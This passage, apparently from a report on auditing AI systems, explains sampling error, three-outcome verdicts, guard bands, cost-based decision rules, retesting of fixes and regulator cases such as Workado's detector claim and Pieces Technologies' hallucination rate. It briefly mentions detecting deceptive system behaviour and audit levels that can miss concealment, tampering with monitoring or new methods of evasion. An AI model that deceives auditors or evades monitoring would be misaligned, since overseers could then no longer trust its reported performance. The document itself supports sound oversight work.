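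A monitoring sample has sampling error like any other. If the auditor marks 500 answers a month and the failure rate is 3%, the margin is ±1.5 points, so a rise to 4% could easily go unnoticed for a while. Complaint counts, which vendors may be tempted to use instead because they cost nothing to collect, depend on both the failure rate and the share of failures that users report. If users report 2% of failures and complaints then double, the assistant may be failing twice as often, or users may now be reporting 4% of failures, and the auditor can't tell which from the count alone. Users also don't report errors they never notice, such as a wrong amount that looks right.

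Rao and colleagues list several other gaps. Practitioners struggle to detect gradual changes in a system's behaviour, keep logs when it runs across many machines, and identify deceptive behaviour. They also share little information about incidents, and have not settled how often to monitor or how much of the monitoring to automate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

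Monitoring also can't replace a test before release when the first failures would do serious or irreversible harm. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong registration deadline in October, the error may show up in the logs by November, but the voters who relied on it will already have missed the deadline.

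## How should a test result become a verdict and a recommendation?

After measuring a failure rate and judging how far it applies to real use, an auditor has to tell a customer or regulator what to do about it. "Significant" or "not significant" is a poor answer. The table shows four possible results for the billing assistant, whose vendor claims a failure rate of at most 5%.

| Failures | Observed rate | Test of the claim | 90% interval |
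|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 200 | 4.0% | Not significant | 2.0% to 7.1% |
| 80 in 2,000 | 4.0% | Not significant | 3.3% to 4.8% |
| 24 in 200 | 12.0% | Significant | 8.4% to 16.5% |
| 5,200 in 100,000 | 5.2% | Significant | 5.1% to 5.3% |

Both samples with a 4% failure rate are "not significant", but only the larger one gives good evidence that the assistant stays within the tolerance. Both significant results are evidence against the claim, but 24 failures in 200 suggest a failure rate at least 1.7 times the permitted rate, while 5,200 in 100,000 suggest one only slightly above it.

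### Three verdicts and what to do about each

The interval is a better basis for a verdict. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard for checking products against specified limits, allows three outcomes: assurance of conformity, assurance of non-conformity, and an inconclusive result.

If the whole interval is within the tolerance, the auditor can accept the claim. With 80 failures in 2,000, even the upper end of the interval is 4.8%. The acceptance covers only the version and the kinds of question the auditor tested.

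If the whole interval is beyond the tolerance, the auditor should require correction. With 24 failures in 200, even the lower end is 8.4%. How drastic the correction should be depends on how far the failure rate exceeds the tolerance and how much harm each failure does. A vendor might have to withdraw an assistant that gets 12% of bills wrong, but could reasonably have a month to fix one that gets 5.2% wrong.

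If the interval contains the tolerance, as it does with 8 failures in 200, the data support neither verdict. ISO's standard deliberately gives no rule for what to do next. A sensible default is to collect more data and restrict use in the meantime, for example by having staff check every answer that quotes an amount. Without a restriction, the vendor would have little reason to help collect the data. If the true failure rate is 4%, the auditor needs a new sample of about 2,700 questions for an 80% chance of accepting the claim.

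ISO recommends planning for two stages from the start, because a system that narrowly complies will often not pass at the first stage. The auditor then has to divide the permitted error rate between the stages. If each stage uses a fresh sample and a 5% significance level, a system exactly at the tolerance could pass nearly 10% of the time. Using 2.5% at each stage keeps that chance at or below 5%.

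Having three possible verdicts would also have helped in the first British test of police facial recognition. The system falsely matched only seven people, so the verdict on race should have been "inconclusive" instead of "equitable".

### Guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has dealt with this problem for much longer. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces JCGM 106, an international guide to deciding whether an item meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. The guide separates the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. A decision rule states in advance how the two relate.

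Under "simple acceptance", an item passes if its measured value is within the tolerance. When a measurement is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so users of this rule usually also cap the uncertainty. In one example from legal metrology, twice the standard error may be at most a third of the permitted error. A similar cap for a 5% tolerance would require about 680 questions.

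The alternative is a guard band, a gap between the tolerance limit and the acceptance limit. In guarded acceptance, the acceptance limit is stricter than the tolerance limit, which protects the public, while in guarded rejection it is looser, which protects the producer. The guide's example of guarded rejection is a speed limit of 100 km/h, enforced with a radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the police issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more, they can be at least 99.9% sure that each ticketed driver was speeding.

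The tests of the billing assistant already contain guard bands. If the provider must prove that its failure rate is below the 5% tolerance, the auditor accepts at most 4 failures in 200 questions, or 2%, which leaves a guard band of 3 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the auditor can accept up to 83 failures, and the guard band shrinks to less than one point. The table shows how the choice of rule shifts the risk with 200 questions.

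| Rule | Most failures allowed | Assistant with a 3% failure rate wrongly fails | Assistant with an 8% failure rate wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 4 | 72% | under 0.1% |
| Simple acceptance | 10 | 4% | 7% |
| Guarded rejection | 15 | under 0.1% | 46% |

With a fixed sample, lowering the risk of one kind of wrong verdict always raises the risk of the other. The guide gives the example of a factory where 10 of every 100 resistors are outside the specification. If the factory sets its acceptance limits tighter than the specification, it ships 84 of every 100 resistors, only one of which is bad, but it also scraps 7 good ones. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that requires analysing the costs.

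ISO also says that the tolerance should not include an allowance for uncertainty. If a regulator can accept 5% failures but writes 3% into the rule to be safe, an auditor may add a second guard band without knowing about the first.

### Setting the error rates from their costs

Suppose an auditor tests two systems with 200 cases each. One sorts X-rays by urgency and the other recommends books. Each has a true failure rate of either 3%, which is acceptable, or 8%, which is not, and experience suggests that one system in ten has the higher rate. Then

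expected cost = 0.9 × P(fails | rate is 3%) × cost of failing a good system + 0.1 × P(passes | rate is 8%) × cost of passing a bad system

The null hypothesis is that the rate is 3%, so the significance level is the chance of failing a good system. At the usual 5% level, a system passes with up to 10 failures.

| | X-ray sorter | Book recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of passing a bad system | $20 million | $10,000 |
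| Cost of failing a good system | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost at the usual 5% level | $145,000 | $1,900 |
| Cheapest rule | Pass with up to 7 failures | Pass with up to 13 failures |
| Significance level under that rule | 25% | 0.3% |
| Expected cost under that rule | $62,000 | $400 |

The usual 5% level is far too lenient for the X-ray sorter and too strict for the book recommender. With 9 failures in 200, the auditor should fail the X-ray sorter and pass the book recommender. If the auditor swapped the null hypothesis so that the provider had to prove its case, Type I and Type II errors would swap names, but the rules with the lowest expected loss would stay the same.

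An auditor can also use the calculation to decide whether more data is worth paying for. Testing the X-ray sorter on 400 cases would cut its expected cost from $62,000 to about $14,000, so the extra 200 cases are worth buying if they cost less than $48,000.

One could object that people will never agree on how large these losses are. A company can document the revenue it loses from a delay, but a missed fracture has no market price, and the patients who would suffer it may have no say in the estimate. People can also dispute the figure of one bad system in ten.

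These are good reasons to publish the assumptions, but a fixed 5% level relies on assumptions too. In this example, it is the best choice only if passing a bad system is between about 4 and 12 times as bad as failing a good one. An auditor who uses it for both systems assumes that range for both without saying so. The parties don't need to agree on an exact ratio, since any ratio from about 95 to 250 leads to the same rule for the X-ray sorter. If their estimates lead to different rules, a regulator can choose one before the test and give reasons.

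### What audit regimes ask for

Most audit regimes describe confidence in words. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must have an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which it defines as a high but not absolute level, without giving a percentage.

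For each legal obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Like a positive conclusion, a negative one needs reasonable assurance, in this case that the platform did not comply. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance either way has to explain why, so the rules allow for an inconclusive result, although they don't name it.

An auditor should not conclude "positive with comments" when the interval straddles the tolerance. That conclusion means the auditor is satisfied that the platform complied but has remarks on its benchmarks or suggestions for improvement, and such an interval is not enough evidence of compliance. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of obligations.

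Other parts of the regulation fit statistical testing well. Before they start, auditors must set their criteria and a "materiality threshold", the point at which deviations would affect their conclusions. They must also justify their sample size and report any later change of method. If they recommend specific measures, they must explain how these would affect the materiality threshold.

Early practice was less rigorous. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the first audit reports and found that the accounting firm EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from. If EY found exceptions, it checked at least 15 more. KPMG and Deloitte gave less detail about how they chose their samples.

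A sample of 25 items with no failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate. The 95% upper limit on the rate is 11.3%, and a process that fails 5% of the time would produce such a sample 28% of the time. EY specified an error margin of 5% in its audit of Snapchat. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 items with no failures. A small sample may be enough to confirm that a company follows a procedure at all, especially alongside documents and interviews, but the report should make clear whether the sample was used for that or to estimate how often the procedure fails.

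Proposals for AI audits try to define assurance more precisely. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels for the most capable AI systems:

| Level | Typical duration | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas not sampled |
| 3, high | Several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
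| 4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all such systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and at least $1 million for level 2. Like the significance level in the X-ray example, the assurance level should depend partly on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

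A level of assurance is different from a confidence level, and readers need to know both. An auditor at level 1 can calculate a very narrow 95% interval even though the company may have supplied a different model from the one it sells. An auditor with complete access may have only 20 observations. In the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for level 1, a three-week test found "no evidence" of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion would be more useful with the number of attempts and the chance of detecting such an ability.

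In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing. The company usually runs the tests and submits the evidence to an independent auditor, who checks it against published criteria. The public report states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome, the auditor's formal opinion and the level of assurance. The researchers, who are affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, have applied the framework to New York City's law on hiring tools. They add criteria on governance and risk assessment to the statistical ones, and list significance tests and power analysis among the ways to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

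Publishing a result for each criterion makes an audit easier to check. But if the only options are "met" and "not met", a company with too little data gets the same result as one whose system clearly fails or one whose system clearly passes. Adding a third option, "not established", would solve this.

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), published in July, is aimed at British regulators. Its five recommendations are to:

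- give part of government responsibility for finding gaps in AI regulation
- evaluate systems in the conditions in which people use them
- let regulators require companies to generate evidence about high-risk systems
- build statistical expertise within regulators
- give organisations that use AI clear statistical guidance

The power to require evidence matters most when results are inconclusive, because an auditor who asks for 2,700 more answers needs a way to get them. The Royal Statistical Society also considers one-off approval weak oversight, and wants organisations to have a defined method for testing whether an updated model matches the old one before releasing it. A non-inferiority test would do this. The recommendations don't include error rates or sample sizes, so regulators would still have to choose them.

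### What a report has to state

To rely on a verdict, outsiders need enough information to recalculate it and to see what the auditor could have missed. A report should include:

- The hypotheses, tolerance and decision rule, with the date on which the auditor fixed them and any later changes. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the auditor chose the tolerance after seeing the results.
- The sampling frame, meaning the log or list from which the auditor drew the sample, and how the auditor drew it.
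- The sample size, including the number of independent documents or people, and any cases the auditor left out.
- The number of failures and the interval, with its confidence level.
- The power of the test to detect a stated departure.
- Every test the auditor ran, including abandoned and repeated ones.

For 8 failures in 200, the opinion could be quite short:

> We tested version 3.2 on 200 questions drawn at random from October's log. It failed on 8 (4.0%; 90% interval 2.0% to 7.1%). The result is inconclusive because the interval includes the 5% tolerance, which was set on 1 October. This test had a 63% chance of passing an assistant with a 2% failure rate and an 86% chance of failing one with a 10% rate. We ran no other tests. We recommend testing 2,700 more questions and having staff check all quoted amounts until that testing is finished.

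The opinion should also state when it expires. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. Here, it would make sense for the opinion to lapse after a new version of the assistant, a new price list or a marked change in the mix of questions.

### Checking that a fix worked

Suppose the assistant fails on 24 of 200 questions, and the vendor says it has corrected the problem. The quickest check is to ask the 24 questions again, but this can make a useless fix look effective. If the vendor has changed nothing and the assistant has a 12% chance of failing on any question, it will fail on only about 3 of the 24 the second time. The vendor could then report that it had fixed 88% of the failures.

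This is regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme when someone measures them again. The same happens with topics. Suppose an auditor asks 50 questions on each of 20 topics, and the true failure rate is 5% on all of them. The worst topic will have an observed failure rate of about 11% on average, by chance. If the vendor then applies a fix that changes nothing, the topic's expected failure rate in the next test is 5%, so the problem will seem to have halved.

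A before-and-after comparison that follows a bad result can make a fix look more effective than it was. Under the EU rules, auditors have to compare how platforms addressed risks before and after introducing safety measures. If a platform introduced a measure because of an unusually bad month, some improvement would probably have followed anyway. A comparison group without the measure, or several earlier measurements, would help auditors separate the measure's effect from chance.

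To find out whether the corrected assistant complies, the auditor should draw a fresh random sample from all of its questions. The vendor may have trained the assistant on the original 24, and a change that improves refund answers can make others worse. Asking the old questions again can still show whether particular errors are gone, but the results shouldn't count towards the new failure rate.

The tolerance should stay at 5%. "Significantly better than before" is too weak a standard, because a very bad system can improve and still be bad. If the assistant failed on 120 of 1,000 questions before the fix and 70 of 1,000 afterwards, the improvement is highly significant. But the 90% interval for the new failure rate runs from 5.7% to 8.5%, so the assistant still fails the audit.

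The retest may also need a larger sample than the original test. If the fix reduces the true failure rate to 3%, the retest needs about 630 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the assistant complies. The vendor should not be allowed to keep requesting retests until the assistant passes. With a fresh sample and a 5% significance level each time, an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly at the tolerance has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. The auditor should agree on the number of attempts with the vendor in advance, divide the error rate among them and report them all.

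## What have regulators done with test results?

Regulators can order changes that auditors can only recommend. American authorities have acted on two advertised accuracy figures, one for a tool that detects AI-written text and one for a tool that summarises medical records. They did not publish a test of their own in either case.

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold subscriptions to an "AI Content Detector" that it advertised as 98.3% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI model had written a text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement over this claim in April 2025 and made it final that August.

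According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind the detector nor tested it on the texts its customers submitted. Two students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts, and put it online with their test results. Workado advertised the model's accuracy on academic text to people who were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

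When the FTC announced the settlement, it reported that "independent testing" had found an accuracy of 53% on general text, and one of its officials compared the product to a coin toss. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, repeated the 53% as an accuracy rate. But the complaint gives 53.2% as the model's true positive rate, the share of AI-written texts it detected. The tests were the students' own, and the best accuracy they found on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic texts was 74.5%.

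If half the texts in the mix were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the share of human-written texts that the model classified correctly, *h*, follows from

(53.2% + *h*)/2 = 74.5%, so *h* = 95.8%

A coin toss would wrongly label half of all human-written texts as AI-generated, while this model would mislabel about 4% of them, which matters a great deal to a student suspected of cheating. But the results still don't support Workado's claim, because the model's overall accuracy on any mix of human and AI text would be between 53.2% and 95.8%.

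The complaint describes the test data only as "large datasets". *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, an online summary by the students, Sivesind and Winje, lists test sets of 4,500 Wikipedia articles and 3,000 research abstracts. If the 53.2% comes from the Wikipedia set and half of those articles were AI-written, the sample was 2,250 texts and the 95% interval runs from 51.1% to 55.3%.

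The summary gives the model's accuracy on the abstracts as 98.2%, with an interval from 97.7% to 98.7%, so Workado had a precise figure for the wrong population. A detector from the same project, trained on both abstracts and Wikipedia articles, had an F1 score of 99.7% on the Wikipedia articles and 82.9% on the abstracts.

Refuting the 98% claim would have taken little data. An auditor could give the detector six randomly chosen AI-written texts and reject the claim if it misses two or more. A detector that catches 98% of such texts would fail this test 0.6% of the time, and one that catches 53.2% would fail 86% of the time. If the auditor uses a mix of texts and the true accuracy is 74.5%, eleven texts are enough for an 81% chance of rejection.

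Proving the claim would have been much harder. Workado would have needed 149 texts without an error to show with 95% confidence that the accuracy was at least 98%. If the true accuracy on customers' texts had been 98.3%, Workado would have needed about 13,000 texts for an 80% chance of showing this.

### The terms of the order

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Such evidence means tests, research or other expert evidence produced objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. It must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" by the standards of the field. The order sets no sample size, confidence level or margin of error.

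It is more specific about the records Workado must keep. These are its test data, the number of texts of each kind, any statistical analysis, and records of how it kept training data out of the tests. The company must also keep its reasons for thinking that the test data suit how customers will use the product. Writing down those reasons honestly in 2023 would probably have exposed the problem with the abstracts.

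The order, which lasts 20 years, also requires Workado to email its subscribers and file compliance reports for several years. It imposes no fine or refunds, but each future violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The email tells customers that the FTC says the company lacked proof of its 98% claim. It omits the 53.2% and 74.5% figures, which would have helped customers decide how far to trust their earlier results.

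Outsiders will find it hard to check any new claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions a provision on this "public statement" but doesn't contain that provision. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the duty to hold evidence was enough.

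### Why the regulator doesn't need the true rate

American advertising law requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it, as the FTC reaffirms in a policy statement on substantiation. The complaint against Workado therefore alleges that the 98% figure was false or misleading, or that the company couldn't substantiate it when it made the claim. The second allegation is about what evidence the company had, so the FTC can establish it without measuring the detector's accuracy.

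This shifts the burden of proof to the seller. With 8 failures in 200, the billing assistant's vendor wins if the regulator has to prove the claim false, but loses if the vendor has to prove it true. A vendor with no test results also loses, even if its assistant is excellent.

How much evidence counts as a reasonable basis depends on the case. The FTC considers what the company is selling, what it claims, how much buyers gain if the claim is true and lose if it is false, how hard the evidence is to gather, and how much of it specialists would expect. The law firm Davis+Gilbert traces this test to an FTC case against Pfizer over a sunburn treatment.

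The standard of evidence should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm, as with an audit's error rates. A company can also raise the standard for itself by what it claims. According to an FTC notice to advertisers, anyone who calls a claim "scientifically proven" must already have evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientists.

Substantiating a claim can take thousands of marked answers, and a small company with a good product may have to stay silent because it can't afford them. But it can still sell the product and advertise the accuracy it has shown. With 8 failures in 200, the vendor could truthfully advertise a failure rate of "4% in a test of 200 questions, with a 90% interval from 2.0% to 7.1%".

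### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement by the model. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced that an investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

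The announcement gives no sample size, error count or estimate of the true rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. Its reply, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), gives no counts either. The company said it had developed its own system for classifying errors by severity because the industry had none.

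A reader therefore can't judge who was right. The answer depends on which errors count as severe and what the 100,000 refers to. If it refers to individual statements, and a summary contains 20 of them, a rate of 1 in 100,000 allows a severe error in about 1 in 5,000 summaries.

If the claim refers to summaries, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 of them without a severe error to support it with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The table shows how many summaries the state would have had to check for an 80% chance of refuting the claim at the 5% level.

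| True rate of severe errors | Summaries to check | Severe errors needed to refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 900,000 | 15 |

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had already produced more than 5.4 million summaries. The expensive part of a test would have been having clinicians compare hundreds of thousands of them with the patients' records.

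The law firm Goodwin (2024) notes that the Texas consumer protection statute bans, among other things, statements that a seller knows to be materially misleading. To win on that ground, the state would have had to show both that the advertised rate was wrong and that Pieces knew it. If the true rate was only twice the advertised one, showing that the rate was wrong could alone have required a sample of 900,000 summaries. The law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the legal blog Privacy World (2024), but the settlement included none.

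Pieces agreed to five years of disclosure, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Whenever the company advertises an accuracy figure, it must define the metric and explain how it calculated the figure, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses of its products.

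These terms handle the vague definition of "severe" well, but sampling uncertainty less well. WilmerHale's account of them mentions no duty to publish the number of summaries checked or a margin of error, though a careful description of the method would include both. The exemption for audited claims could leave readers with less information than the ordinary rule, because a company with a supportive audit does not have to explain its metric in the advertisement.

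The settlement also moved Pieces closer to the federal standard. According to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024), the company agreed to avoid "unsubstantiated" claims about accuracy as well as false ones, and the state will monitor compliance periodically until 2029. If Pieces repeats the claim without evidence, Texas should have a much easier case than it had in 2024.

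### Other cases, and a dispute over "accuracy"

Several other American cases involved missing tests. In January 2025, the FTC finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The company could have substantiated a claim that any difference was below a stated margin, but never the claim as worded. The next month, the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, a seller of legal documents that called its service a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000.

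In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It alleged that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The dispute was about what the companies had claimed to offer, which a regulator can settle from contracts and technical records without estimating an error rate. The lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia over Grok's sexualised images also focus on design and marketing.

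In July 2026, the FTC published a draft policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which could make measured accuracy more important. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the draft warns that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) emphasises that the legal risk comes from changes a developer doesn't clearly disclose.

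Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They want the FTC to withdraw the draft and focus on protecting consumers.

Statistics can settle only part of this dispute. Suppose a developer asks a model the same 1,000 factual questions before and after a change. If 30 answers go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002. But the test requires agreement on which answers are right. If the change alters how a hiring tool scores applicants from different groups, there may be no correct scores to compare against, and the two sides could accept every number and still disagree about whether the new scores are less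 accurate.

### What the EU requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Before selling such a system, providers must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance. They must also keep dated test reports and state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in its instructions.

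Setting the threshold in advance is good statistical practice, but the Act doesn't prescribe an error rate or sample size, or require a confidence interval next to the declared accuracy. A provider whose system got 49 of 50 cases right could declare an accuracy of 98%, although the 95% interval runs from 89.4% to 99.9%. Technical standards could specify the interval and how to draw the sample.

In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

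Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Under the code, evaluations should be rigorous and have internal validity (sound results under the test conditions), external validity (results that hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Developers choose the number of trials and the error rates themselves.

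The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, which lets it check the developer's figures. In a dispute over a rare behaviour, it could need as many trials as Texas would have needed to challenge Pieces.

### Which remedies suit weak evidence?

A regulator with an uncertain result can still act, but the remedy should depend on the cost of being wrong.

| Remedy | Example | Cost if the system was better than the regulator thought |
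|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a claim | Workado | The company loses a selling point until it has evidence |
| Explaining the metric | Pieces | The company does some extra work |
| Keeping test records | Workado | The company pays for storage and paperwork |
| Notifying customers | Workado | The company's reputation suffers, perhaps permanently |
| Suspending use | Rite Aid, a drugstore chain | People lose the benefits of a useful system |
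| Payment | Cox Media Group | The company loses money it may not have owed |

The first three measures are reasonable even when the true rate is unknown, because they produce better evidence or can end once the company has it. Suspension and payment need a stronger case. A December 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after the FTC alleged thousands of false matches. Essex Police voluntarily paused its cameras after one study and resumed eight months later with a changed system.

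The published terms for Workado and Pieces do not adjust any remedy for the margin of error in the test results. This did little harm in Workado's case, because the gap between 98% and 74.5% was far larger than any plausible sampling error. It would matter in a closer case, such as a vendor that claims a 5% failure rate but fails 16 of 200 tests, or 8%. A regulator that refused to act would be ignoring a statistically significant result, but it would overstate what it knows if it treated 8% as the exact failure rate.

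### How Medicare claims money back from a sample

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has long had a rule for this situation. A clinic may submit thousands of claims for payment, too many for anyone to review. Contractors review a random sample, measure how much Medicare overpaid on it, and extrapolate to all the claims. Under CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), from the agency that runs Medicare, they normally demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval:

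demand = estimated total overpayment − 1.28 × standard error

If the sampling is sound and the normal approximation holds, the demand exceeds the true overpayment about 10% of the time. The uncertainty favors the provider, and the government can recover money without first paying for a very precise estimate.

Iowa HHS's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023) does a similar calculation for Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, at a 95% confidence level. Reviewers find $4,460 of errors in payments of $29,750, a rate of 15.00%. They subtract a 4.18-point margin of error and apply the remaining 10.82% to total payments of $1,700,000. The state therefore claims $183,940, compared with $255,000 without the subtraction. A sample four times as large would halve the margin and, at the same error rate, raise the claim to about $219,000. The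 state can compare that gain with the cost of reviewing more payments.

The government can lose nearly all of the money it seeks to recover if its sample is flawed. In one case, the Medicare Appeals Council agreed that an extrapolation was invalid and limited the recovery to the overpayments found in the sampled claims. In Iowa's example, that would reduce the recovery from $183,940 to $4,460. The agency therefore has a strong reason to draw the sample correctly and keep records of how it did so.

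An AI regulator could use the same rule to set compensation. Suppose the billing assistant answered 100,000 questions, and its vendor must pay customers $10 for every failure above the promised 5%.

| Failures | Observed rate | Lower limit (one-sided 90%) | Payment using the observed rate | Payment using the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in 200 | 8.0% | 5.6% | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| 160 in 2,000 | 8.0% | 7.2% | $30,000 | $22,000 |
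| 24 in 200 | 12.0% | 9.1% | $70,000 | $41,000 |

The vendor pays something in each case, and the regulator can justify a larger payment by collecting more data. To keep the vendor from benefiting by withholding data, the regulator would need access to the full log, the right to draw the sample, and a rule that counts missing records as failures.

Medicare recovers money that the provider was never entitled to, so the size of the overpayment sets the remedy. But a fine is also meant to deter. If regulators catch only one false claim in ten, a fine based on a cautious estimate of the harm will be too small to discourage the rest. The regulator could add a penalty for advertising without evidence, whatever the failure rate. If a severe error can kill a patient, the regulator should restrict the system while the result is uncertain and work out the compensation later.
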